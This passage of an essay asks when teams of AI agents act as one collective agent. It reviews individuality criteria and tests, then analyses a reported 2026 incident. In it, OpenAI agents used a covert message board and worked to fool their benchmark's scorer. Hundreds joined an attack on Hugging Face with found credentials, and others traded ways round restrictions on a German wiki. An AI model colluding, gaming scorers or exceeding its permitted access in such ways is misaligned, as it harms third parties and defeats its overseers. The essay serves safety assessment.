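agents. The coordinator divides the task and writes instructions for each subordinate. The subordinates work separately, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and send back short reports. They often share a memory, such as a folder of files that all of them can read and change. The coordinator then combines the reports or sends further instructions.

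The parts of such a team depend on one another for information. A subordinate may have only the information the coordinator sent it, and the coordinator may have only what the reports contain. But their specialisation is shallow. A subordinate that tests code is usually a copy of a general-purpose model, and with different instructions it could plan the project or do all of it, so in Michod's terms its counterfactual performance is still high. A tool that only runs code is more like a skin cell, which new instructions could not turn into a whole animal.

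Whether the team outperforms one agent depends strongly on the task. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus 4 coordinator with Claude Sonnet 4 subordinates beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal test of research questions. But its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as much. On a related test of web browsing, Anthropic found that the amount of text used explained most of the differences in performance, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using more text.

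*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by giving every configuration the same tools and a matched budget of text. It compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, using models from three developers. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different figures at the same time, teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On web browsing, the best kind of team did about 9% better. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the ones before it, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

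The losses may occur because messages use up part of a fixed budget that agents could otherwise use on the problem, and because a summary may leave out a detail that a later step needs. Kim and colleagues also found that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator, which can catch some mistakes before they spread. Teams helped less, or did harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so by that threshold teams may no longer be worth using for many of the same tasks.

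A team can do worse than its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of language models that discussed problems freely, without fixed roles. The teams fell short of their most expert member by up to 37.6%, even when told which member that was. The agents tended to compromise between expert and inexpert views.

None of these results shows whether a team is one agent. Three agents that search three different archives will find more than one agent would in the same time, but their finds only add up, as in the task of reporting both bits. Poor performance doesn't rule out a single agent, because a tightly integrated collective can still be bad at its task. An assessor can learn from the comparisons that testing a single agent will understate the danger from a team on tasks that divide easily and may overstate it on tasks with long chains of dependent steps.

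### Removing a part

A more direct way to measure dependence is to remove or replace one part and record how much worse the collective does. Suppose a team with a planner, two coders and a tester completes 70% of its tasks. Without the planner it completes 40%, and without the tester 55%. Without one of the coders it still completes 68%, because the other does the work, but without both it completes none. An assessor who removed parts only one at a time would conclude that coding hardly mattered, so the assessor has to remove interchangeable parts together.

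The opposite error occurs in the XOR task. Removing either agent lowers the score by 50 points, so the two losses add up to 100, although the pair scores only 50 points above guessing. The drop in score when a part is removed shows that the team needs that part, but not how much of the team's performance to credit to it.

An assessor who removes an agent should give its share of the computing budget to the agents that remain. Otherwise the team may do worse only because it has done less work. Replacing an agent can show what the team relied on it for. If the team does worse with a fresh copy of the same model, it was relying on something the old copy had learned or stored. If a fresh copy does just as well but a different model does not, the team depends on the original model's abilities.

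The most important agent in a group can change during a task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles together. They measured dependence without removing any agents, by calculating how much a small change in one agent's state would alter another's actions. An undesigned hierarchy emerged, and it shifted as the agents went from pushing in a straight line to avoiding an obstacle or turning the box. In some training runs one agent led throughout, while in others the leader changed.

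These were small networks, not language models, but the same approach could work on a team that communicates in text. An assessor could change one agent's message and see how the others' next actions differ. This would be worth repeating at several points in a task, because a team may need its coordinator only while that agent is dividing up the work.

A more basic limit is that the removal test measures how much the parts matter to what the collective does, and a machine with no goal can depend on its parts completely. A car will not start without its battery, and its engine, wheels and fuel pump do different jobs that only together move it, yet it is not an agent. Heavy dependence on each part is not necessary for agency either, because a honeybee colony can lose thousands of workers and carry on.

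How the system responds after a part is removed is more informative. A car cannot compensate for a missing battery, but when a honeybee colony loses many of its foragers, younger workers start foraging earlier than usual and the colony keeps collecting food. If a team of AI agents loses its tester and another agent takes over the testing without being told to, the team is behaving more like the colony. The assessor should first check that the agent isn't just following a simple backup rule written by the developer, for example by blocking the team's usual methods in ways the developer did not anticipate.

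## Tests of unified behaviour that need no history of selection

A developer can assemble a team of AI agents in a few minutes and shut it down an hour later. Such a team has no ancestors and may leave no descendants, so most of the evolutionary evidence does not exist for it. It may still act as one agent while it runs. An assessor can test this by changing something and observing how the team responds, much as biologists can test a honeybee colony by removing its foragers.

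Observing a team without changing its circumstances is rarely enough to tell whether it has a common goal, because almost any behaviour fits several goals. A team that fixes ten bugs may be trying to reduce the program's bugs, or its members may each be trying to look productive. These explanations lead to different predictions only when circumstances change, for example when real bugs become hard to find and fake ones are easy to report.

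### Replacing many agents with one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical test. As in Dennett's test, a group counts as an agent if ascribing a goal to it predicts its joint actions well. The members need no leader and may have different objectives, as buyers and sellers in a market do.

The test compares two causal models of the same group. A causal model consists of variables and rules for how each depends on the others, so it predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them. The detailed model gives every part of the group an action and a policy, which is the rule the part follows in choosing its action. A policy can depend on the rest of the situation, such as which actions the environment rewards and what policies the other parts follow. The simple model replaces several parts with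 a single agent that has one policy and one goal.

A mapping matches each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed one and translates their values. For example, the output of a team might be the sum of its members' outputs. The mapping also translates interventions, so that a change to the parts corresponds to a change in the simple model. The simple model may leave out some details of the group.

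The investigator can now predict the effect of a change in two ways: by working it out in the detailed model and translating the result, or by translating the change and working out the result in the simple model. The simple model is a valid causal abstraction if both ways always give the same probabilities:

P(τ(V) after intervention y) = P\*(V\* after intervention ω(y))

Here V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V\* for those of the simple one, τ translates values, and ω translates interventions. The two sides must agree for every intervention that ω covers, and also when nobody intervenes.

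Suppose three AI agents maintain two programs, and an assessor suspects that the team aims to minimise the total number of bugs. In the simple model, the team is one agent that divides its working hours between the programs. If the assessor adds fifty bugs to the first program, the model predicts that most of the hours will move there. If each agent instead keeps working on the program it started with, the model has failed, no matter how many bugs the team was fixing before.

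### Trivial agents

In this framework, something is an agent with a given goal if its policy pursues that goal rationally in every situation the model allows. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response as their standard of rationality. A policy is a best response if no other policy would achieve more of the goal on average, given everything else in the situation, including the policies of the other parts.

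By this definition alone, everything is an agent. If a goal assigns the same value to every outcome, all policies achieve it equally well, so even a rock counts as pursuing it perfectly. Describing the rock this way never leads to a false prediction only because it leads to no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two situations.

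They then prove that a collective can't be a non-trivial agent in the simple model if three conditions hold. The parts' policies must be fixed, so that no change elsewhere would alter them. Every intervention on the simple model must correspond to some intervention on the detailed one. Finally, the mapping must not merge different values of what the collective observes.

Merging can make an unchanged rule look like a change of policy. Suppose a chatbot always replies in the customer's language, but the simple model records only that a customer has written, not in which language. If more French speakers write in, the chatbot will appear to change its policy from mostly English replies to mostly French ones.

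The result suits a team of simple scripts, including one with a backup rule that its developer wrote in advance. It is harder to apply to language models. A model's parameters normally stay the same while it runs, so its policy is fixed if an assessor counts all the instructions and messages the model receives as observations. The theorem could then rule out agency in a team that plainly adapts to new circumstances. If the assessor instead counts the instructions as part of what sets the policy, the theorem no longer applies. I would not take the theorem as reassurance about a team of language models without checking how the assessor classified the instructions.

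### A shared goal may not be enough

Two agents can have exactly the same goal and still not form a single agent. In the earlier case of a better message format that no agent gains by adopting alone, suppose a pair of agents scores 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. Both want the pair to score as high as possible, yet both may stay with the old format, whereas a single agent choosing for both would always pick the new one. The simple model of the pair as one agent therefore allows only one outcome where the detailed model of two agents allows two, so it is not a valid abstraction.

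Jørgensen and colleagues use this game, with unnamed options, to show that whether the pair counts as one agent depends on how its members reason. If each correctly assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick the new format and the pair does count as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such differences in reasoning may be particularly relevant for AI agents, which may deal with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters. An assessor who finds that all members of a team want the same thing therefore still has to check whether they can coordinate on it.

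### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, are the opposite case, where two parts with different goals behave as one agent with a third goal. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's goal is to choose actions with high predictions. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the system as a whole appears to.

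In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues noticed that, according to a standard method for finding an agent's incentives, neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state of the world, although the system as a whole seems to have one. They suggested modelling the pair as a single agent but did not explain what would justify this.

Suppose the actor has two possible actions. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.7. Otherwise, the result is state 0. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. A critic that loses points according to the square of its error does best by predicting the average reward. For action 1, this is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Now suppose the investigator intervenes by swapping the rewards of the two states:

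| | Original rewards | Swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction for action 0 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Critic's prediction for action 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Actor's choice | Action 1 | Action 0 |
| Choice of a single agent that maximises reward | Action 1 | Action 0 |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the last two rows agree for any probabilities, so the single-agent model is a valid abstraction. The model also explains the system's incentive to influence the state, because a single agent that seeks reward has a reason to do so.

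The mapping does not cover interventions on the critic. If someone replaced the critic with one that always rated action 0 higher, the actor would choose action 0 even when it brought less reward, and the single-agent model would no longer predict its behaviour. Similarly, a team of AI agents might respond as one agent when its tasks change but not when someone corrupts one of its members. An assessor who reports that a team passed the test should say which interventions the test covered.

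### Countries as collective agents

Real groups will seldom match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely one can fit. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The values of a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens thus gain from pollution at home up to a point and lose from pollution in the world as a whole. The interventions lowered a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

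The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 sampled interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in a country's. They then tested the model's predictions of pollution on 500 new interventions, under three voting mechanisms. As a baseline, they always predicted the pollution that would occur without intervention.

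| | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The setup partly guaranteed the good fit, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility function. An exact translation must therefore exist, and the remaining error arises because the neural network learned it imperfectly. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its 88.6% is more informative.

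Under the random dictator mechanism, a lottery picks one citizen, whose preferences then determine how much the country pollutes. Each decision serves a consistent set of preferences, but they belong to a different citizen each time. An AI team in which a different member takes charge of each task might likewise look like one agent in any single task, but an assessor who used that task to predict the team's behaviour in the next would often be wrong.

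The simulation is a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions, and Jørgensen and colleagues did not test language-model agents. They suggest applying the framework to debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method depends on the debaters being real opponents. If they colluded, they could form a collective agent with some other aim, so a proof that they do not form one would be valuable. However, the framework describes agents whose policies have stopped changing, so it does not naturally cover teams whose members are still learning.

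### How far a system predicts its own future

A causal model of a group requires some idea of what its parts do, but measures based on information theory need only a record of how the group and its surroundings change over time. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. They wanted a definition that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what kind of life to expect. Under this definition, individuals need not reproduce, individuality comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others.

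The measures use entropy, written H, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues measure how far a system's present state helps predict its next state, beyond what the environment already reveals:

A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ) = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and n is the time step. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the system's next state when only the environment is known. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the system's present state is also known. The difference measures the system's own contribution to its next state. A simpler measure, A\* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), ignores the environment.

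Suppose a team of AI agents works in either a fast mode or a careful mode, each equally likely at the start. The measures then give these values in bits:

| How the team sets its mode at each step | A | A\* |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its current mode | 1 | 1 |
| It copies an operator who picks a mode at random each time | 0 | 0 |
| It copies an operator who picked a mode once and never changes it | 0 | 1 |
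| It switches mode when it receives a signal, which comes at random half the time | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, A\* includes steadiness that comes from the operator rather than the team, and A removes it. In the last row, the team's present mode does not predict its next mode by itself, but the present mode and the signal together predict it perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues associate high values of A\* with organisms and high values of A with colonies of microbes, which regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.

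A high value of either measure is weak evidence of agency. When a hard disk stores a file, its current state predicts its future state very well, but the disk pursues no goal.

Neither measure can find an individual's boundary by itself, because neither ever falls when the investigator counts more of the surroundings as part of the system. Krakauer and colleagues say that drawing a precise boundary would require some penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* builds on their work with a stricter rule. Under this rule, a group of species is an individual only if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and adding anything to the group makes the prediction worse.

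Checking every possible boundary is also impractical. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. With one variable per agent, that is 1,022 ways for ten agents and about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand. An assessor has to start from a few plausible candidates, such as a group of agents that share a memory or a budget.

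Two copies of one AI model that receive the same instructions may produce nearly identical records without ever interacting, so an assessor could mistake them for a single agent. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) deals with a similar problem in cellular automata, which are simulated grids whose cells change by simple rules. Because no information-theoretic property of their contents can distinguish two exact copies, the paper uses interventions to separate individuals. An assessor can do the same with AI agents by changing one copy's instructions. If the other copy carries on as before, the two were already separate.

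Walker, Cisneros and Davies (2012), in *Evolutionary Transitions and Top-Down Causation*, suggest that a major transition occurs when the dominant direction of information flow reverses, so that the whole influences the parts more than the parts influence the whole. They measure this with transfer entropy, which is how much the past of one process improves predictions of another, beyond what the other's own past provides. Their toy model has 1,000 simulated populations, each partly driven by the average of them all. For an AI team, an assessor could compare how well a shared plan predicts the members' next actions with how well their actions predict changes to the plan. A strong flow from the plan would not prove that the team is one agent, since one member or a human operator might be writing the plan.

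### Coordination in a guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied information measures to groups of language-model agents. Each group played a game in which every agent guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the group's size, and heard only whether the total was too high or too low.

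The game is difficult for agents that all behave alike. Suppose ten agents each guess 6 when the target is 50. Their total of 60 is too high, so they all drop to 4, and the new total of 40 is too low. They can swing back and forth for a long time unless some of them keep their guesses the same while others adjust.

The main experiment used 600 groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a persona with an occupation, a personality and values. The rest received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

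One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses predict it:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, and t is the round. A positive score means the group as a whole carries more information about its future than the sum of what its members carry separately. Researchers call this synergy, and the XOR task is the standard example.

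The score can be negative for a tightly coordinated group whose members carry the same information, because the sum counts that information once for each member. Suppose ten copies act identically and each guess carries 0.3 bits about the group's next error. The sum is 3 bits, but Riedl recorded the error in only two categories, so it can hold at most 1 bit and the score is negative.

Only about 3.5% of the groups had a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, no more than expected if none of them were coordinated. Combining all the groups gave very strong evidence of synergy, both overall and for each set of instructions, because many groups showed small effects in the same direction. The test can therefore support a conclusion about this type of group, but an assessor could learn little from it about one particular team.

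Riedl also tested how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's error in the next round. They predicted it only in groups whose agents were told to think about others, and even there, the three agents' guesses predicted little more than those of the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that these groups were stable mainly because their members aligned with the shared feedback. Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, and even more so when they were also told to think about others.

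The three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded. Neither synergy nor shared information predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites these results to argue that developers should run such tests before they attribute a team's good performance to its being more than the sum of its parts.

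In further experiments, three larger models gave similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging back and forth. Riedl stresses that all the evidence comes from one game and that synergy also occurs in very simple systems, such as the spread of a contagion. I would add that every agent's instructions already contained the goal of hitting the target, so the experiment shows how groups coordinate on an assigned goal, but not that they can acquire one of their own.

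### Groups that hold views of their own

Philosophers have tried to say what a group needs, besides coordination, to count as an agent. The best-known answer comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise it, a group can be an agent in its own right if it has:

- representational states, which work like beliefs about how things are
- motivational states, which work like desires about how things should be
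- a capacity to process these states.

The members do not have to share the group's beliefs or desires. This may sound mysterious, but it can happen in an ordinary vote. Suppose three AI agents review a piece of code, and the rule is to release it only if it works and is secure:

| | Does it work? | Is it secure? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
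| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for releasing the code, and a majority also opposes releasing it. Legal scholars first studied this problem in courts with several judges. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives a version in which most judges find that there was a valid contract and most find that the defendant broke it, yet most also find the defendant not liable.

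A group that takes majority votes on everything can therefore end up with contradictory beliefs, and nobody could predict its actions from them. If the three agents vote only on the reasons and derive the conclusion, they release the code although two of them think they shouldn't. They could instead vote only on the conclusion and not release it, but *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that this leaves the group without a view on the reasons. The first procedure works only where the questions divide into reasons and conclusions. A perfect procedure probably doesn't exist, since according to *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014), many proofs show that no method meeting certain plausible conditions can guarantee a consistent group judgment.

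When a group votes on the reasons, its view on release follows from its other views, but most of its members reject that view. In this sense the view belongs to the group. An assessor who interviewed the three agents separately would predict the wrong decision, so an assessor needs to know how a team combines its members' answers as well as what those answers are.

Consistency on one occasion is not enough to show that a group is a single agent. Under a random dictator, a lottery picks one of the three agents to answer all the questions, so the answers are consistent with each other but could change completely the next day. Many AI teams instead have a permanent coordinator, which makes them more predictable, but the team's views may then be only the coordinator's. An assessor could check this by replacing the coordinator and asking the same questions again.

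### Does agency depend on the observer?

All these tests require someone to choose what to measure and where to draw the boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a common definition under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. In their view, whether a system has each property depends on an arbitrary choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

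When a person feels their way with a stick, an investigator can count the stick as part of the agent or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the investigator includes. It is easy to attribute a goal to anything. One can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the program itself counts.

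This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to have definitively discovered how many agents a data centre contains, but it is weaker against the claim that some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues themselves mention that frames could be chosen by their predictive or explanatory power, in the spirit of Dennett, though they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible.

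The voting simulation shows how to do this. Treating a country as one agent cut the prediction error by 88.6% under median voting but increased it under a random dictator. An investigator could choose this frame in both cases, but its accuracy did not depend on the investigator's choice. Attributing a goal to the rock fails by the same standard, because it adds nothing to what gravity already predicts.

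*A coarse-graining account of individuality* applies similar reasoning to biology. It counts a collective as an individual if treating it as one means that prediction takes less computation and allows predictions that would otherwise be infeasible. It models lichens, which are partnerships of fungi and algae. When computing power is limited, one can predict their future effectively by tracking whole lichens instead of each fungus and alga, though with less accuracy.

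An observer who judges frames by predictive success must still decide which predictions matter and how much accuracy to give up. A company that pays for computing time and an assessor who worries about cyberattacks might reasonably divide the same thousand AI agents in different ways. Two frames can also succeed together, as when an ant colony and its individual ants are both predictable. A risk assessor has a clear purpose, so the best frame for them is the one that most reliably predicts harmful behaviour in untested conditions.

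### Combining behaviour with history

Behavioural tests can identify a collective's goal and estimate how well that goal explains what the collective does, which the evolutionary criteria cannot do. An assessor who knows that a team's parts are specialised and that its members don't cheat still doesn't know what the team is trying to achieve. The actor-critic analysis, by contrast, shows that the actor and critic together seek reward, although neither does separately. Behavioural tests also work for groups that have unity of purpose in only some respects, because an assessor can test each activity separately.

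The main weakness of these tests is that they measure only how a collective behaves now, under the changes that someone thought to test. A team built for a single job and a team from a lineage that a developer has been selecting could pass them equally well, although only the second is likely to change under further selection.

The reasons parts cooperate can also be invisible under normal conditions. In a honeybee colony, they become visible only when the colony loses its queen and policing stops. A team of AI agents that cooperate only because their budget is fixed or a coordinator monitors them could pass every test that leaves those controls in place.

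The evolutionary criteria can help an assessor choose which changes to test. If something in the team suppresses conflict, the assessor can switch it off and see whether the members start to compete. If the developer has been selecting teams on a score, the assessor can set up a task in which a high score and a good result require different actions. Such tests are likely to reveal more than random changes, but members that recognise a test may behave differently in it, as the programs in Avida did.

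## The criteria applied to the OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody designed the group or assigned its roles, so it is a better test of the criteria than a team a developer assembled. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed independent account of how the agents organised themselves. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

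### How the group formed

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Each agent had its own task and its own computing budget. Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not give access to the string. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board.

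The agents soon worked out how to calculate the string for any task. But they had read a paper about the benchmark, and they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. Much of their later work was meant to fool this scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed, most of them apparently hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the actual scorer did not check how an agent had found the string, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

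An agent became a member of this group by finding the board. Running on the same model was not enough, since most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined. It was also unnecessary, since about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest ran on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Division of labour

The agents divided the work among themselves. Some looked for credentials, some built shared tools, and some tested ideas about the scorer. During the attack, many took up their own "lanes". Coordinators assigned tasks, and recruiters looked for volunteers for risky experiments.

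About ten hours after the board opened, its founder heard from a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent this successor a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the successor then issued hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Agents often passed on parts of the work they received. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor, though with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

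Even at its most active, the successor issued only a minority of the assignments, and it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack. We can't explain the group's behaviour by one member's goals.

The specialisation was shallow. On 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and turned to Hugging Face within hours. Of the 533 agents already on the board, more than 90% joined the attack, although some took part only briefly. These agents were generalists that could take almost any role, unlike the swimming cells of *Volvox*, which cannot switch to reproducing. One agent, for example, found a way further into Hugging Face's systems that afternoon and was soon coordinating many of the others.

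The agents depended on one another more heavily in some projects. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see how the answer was scored. It could use the board to arrange for information about the scoring to reach other agents after its run ended. An agent working alone would have gained nothing from this, because no other agent could have used the information.

Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. They also say that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult those milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them. By 13 July the group still had no general way to fool the scorer.

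### Rules without penalties

The agents developed rules for sharing things that several of them needed. A file or a project could have an "owner", an agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, and any agent could post VETO against a plan. These rules often worked. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it, because only the owner was supposed to. The teammate looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

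In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. Neither objected to using a sandbox that other agents had broken into.

At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Another posted a HOLD and found that someone had overwritten its work anyway. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's constant activity was blocking a queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause. It concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. They signed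 429 messages that day, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

Honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs, which removes the benefit of cheating. The closest parallel on the board was an agent that set out to undo another's changes. Wijk and colleagues describe no penalty for ignoring a HOLD, and the agents that followed the rules mostly did so without anyone making them.

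The agents also had little reason to compete, because one agent's success did not reduce another's chances and each had its own budget. Conflicts arose over shared files and equipment, where agents could interfere with each other's work. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, although agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks and a few worked on little else. This is good evidence that the agents cooperated readily, but weak evidence that they would have kept cooperating if only some of them could pass.

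The group had high cooperation and some conflict, which puts it somewhere between an organism and a society on Queller and Strassmann's two axes. Mother Jones quotes METR's David Rein, who did not work on the report, as saying that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs" in its infrastructure.

### Sacrifices by agents with little to lose

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Several crashed or ended their runs this way. After one agent tried to force its computing environment to restart and never reported back, others warned against repeating the experiment.

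Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or that called themselves "poisoned". A poisoned agent had seen the calculated string for its task and believed the scorer would disqualify it for this. It thought it had little to lose, while the information could help hundreds of others. The logic of Hamilton's rule allows an agent to accept such a trade even if it values another's success far less than its own.

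The agents' recorded reasoning often followed this pattern. One agent that still had a very large budget worried about giving it up, then decided that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. Another, called KAM1196A, promised to take part in an experiment but later tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter reminded the agent that it was poisoned and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it would keep its promise, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

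Agent 49903, which had more at stake, chose differently. It had invented one of these experiments, and other agents had tried it at some risk to themselves. When its own turn came, it estimated the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20% and the likely benefit at less than 5%, and called off the experiment.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes the agents' willingness to help as "peer altruism". The term fits agents that spent effort on others with no benefit to themselves. But the sacrifices do not show that the agents valued the group's success as highly as their own, because in the cases we know most about, the agents estimated that they were giving up little.

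### Successors but no offspring

When the founder passed its notes to a successor, the group continued even though its members changed, much as a body replaces its cells. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the same board and also began signing messages. In both cases one group persisted, but it did not produce a second group that inherited its traits.

Individual conventions on the board spread by copying. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent seems to have invented the mailbox independently. Another agent saw a mailbox of this kind the next day, copied the idea, and eventually received 124 entries in its own. Unlike the group that used them, such conventions came close to meeting Lewontin's three conditions, because they varied, spread at different rates and kept their form when copied.

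There were also other boards, including one that the same agents had started about five hours before the main board. It attracted far fewer agents, but this difference does not show selection among groups. The founder of the main board did not know about the earlier one, so neither board descended from the other, and an agent could use both.

A board that existed before the evaluation began is a better candidate for a parent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces it to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI took that board offline in early July, but its incident leaders did not recognise what it was. The agents that built a new board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was active.

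Training could therefore have passed on a tendency to build boards. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and it believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work together. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it had trained the model to advance persistence and collaboration between agents. If agents that used the first board earned higher rewards in training, the resulting model would be more likely to build another. Wijk and colleagues did not study how training produced the behaviour, so this is only a possibility.

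Even if this is correct, only a disposition of the model passed from May to July. For the board itself to have reproduced, its particular traits would have to reappear in the new one, but the new agents stored their messages differently and had to develop most of their rules from scratch. An investigator could test for inheritance by training models alongside boards with different rules, then checking whether each model's agents recreate the rules of the board it was trained alongside.

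### Posts on a German wiki

AI agents had also gathered on a little-used German-language wiki a few weeks earlier. According to collusion.wiki, a site that publishes the records, they made about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names in May and June 2026. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and most of the edits came from computers of the kind OpenAI rents. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) cites a September Reuters report in which OpenAI acknowledged a "wiki incident".

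The agents on the wiki had to answer a series of questions within tight time limits. They could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. Many received questions that others had already answered, so they posted answers, asked for missing ones and traded ways around their restrictions. They first posted links on 24 May, began coordinating in large numbers on 16 June, and made about 13,000 edits in the following week. When one agent noticed that an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it created a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The posts almost stopped on 22 June, a day after OpenAI employees appear to have started visiting the wiki.

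According to the site, these agents were probably distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Its account is based only on what the agents posted, without access to their reasoning, and does not establish whether the task was part of training or testing.

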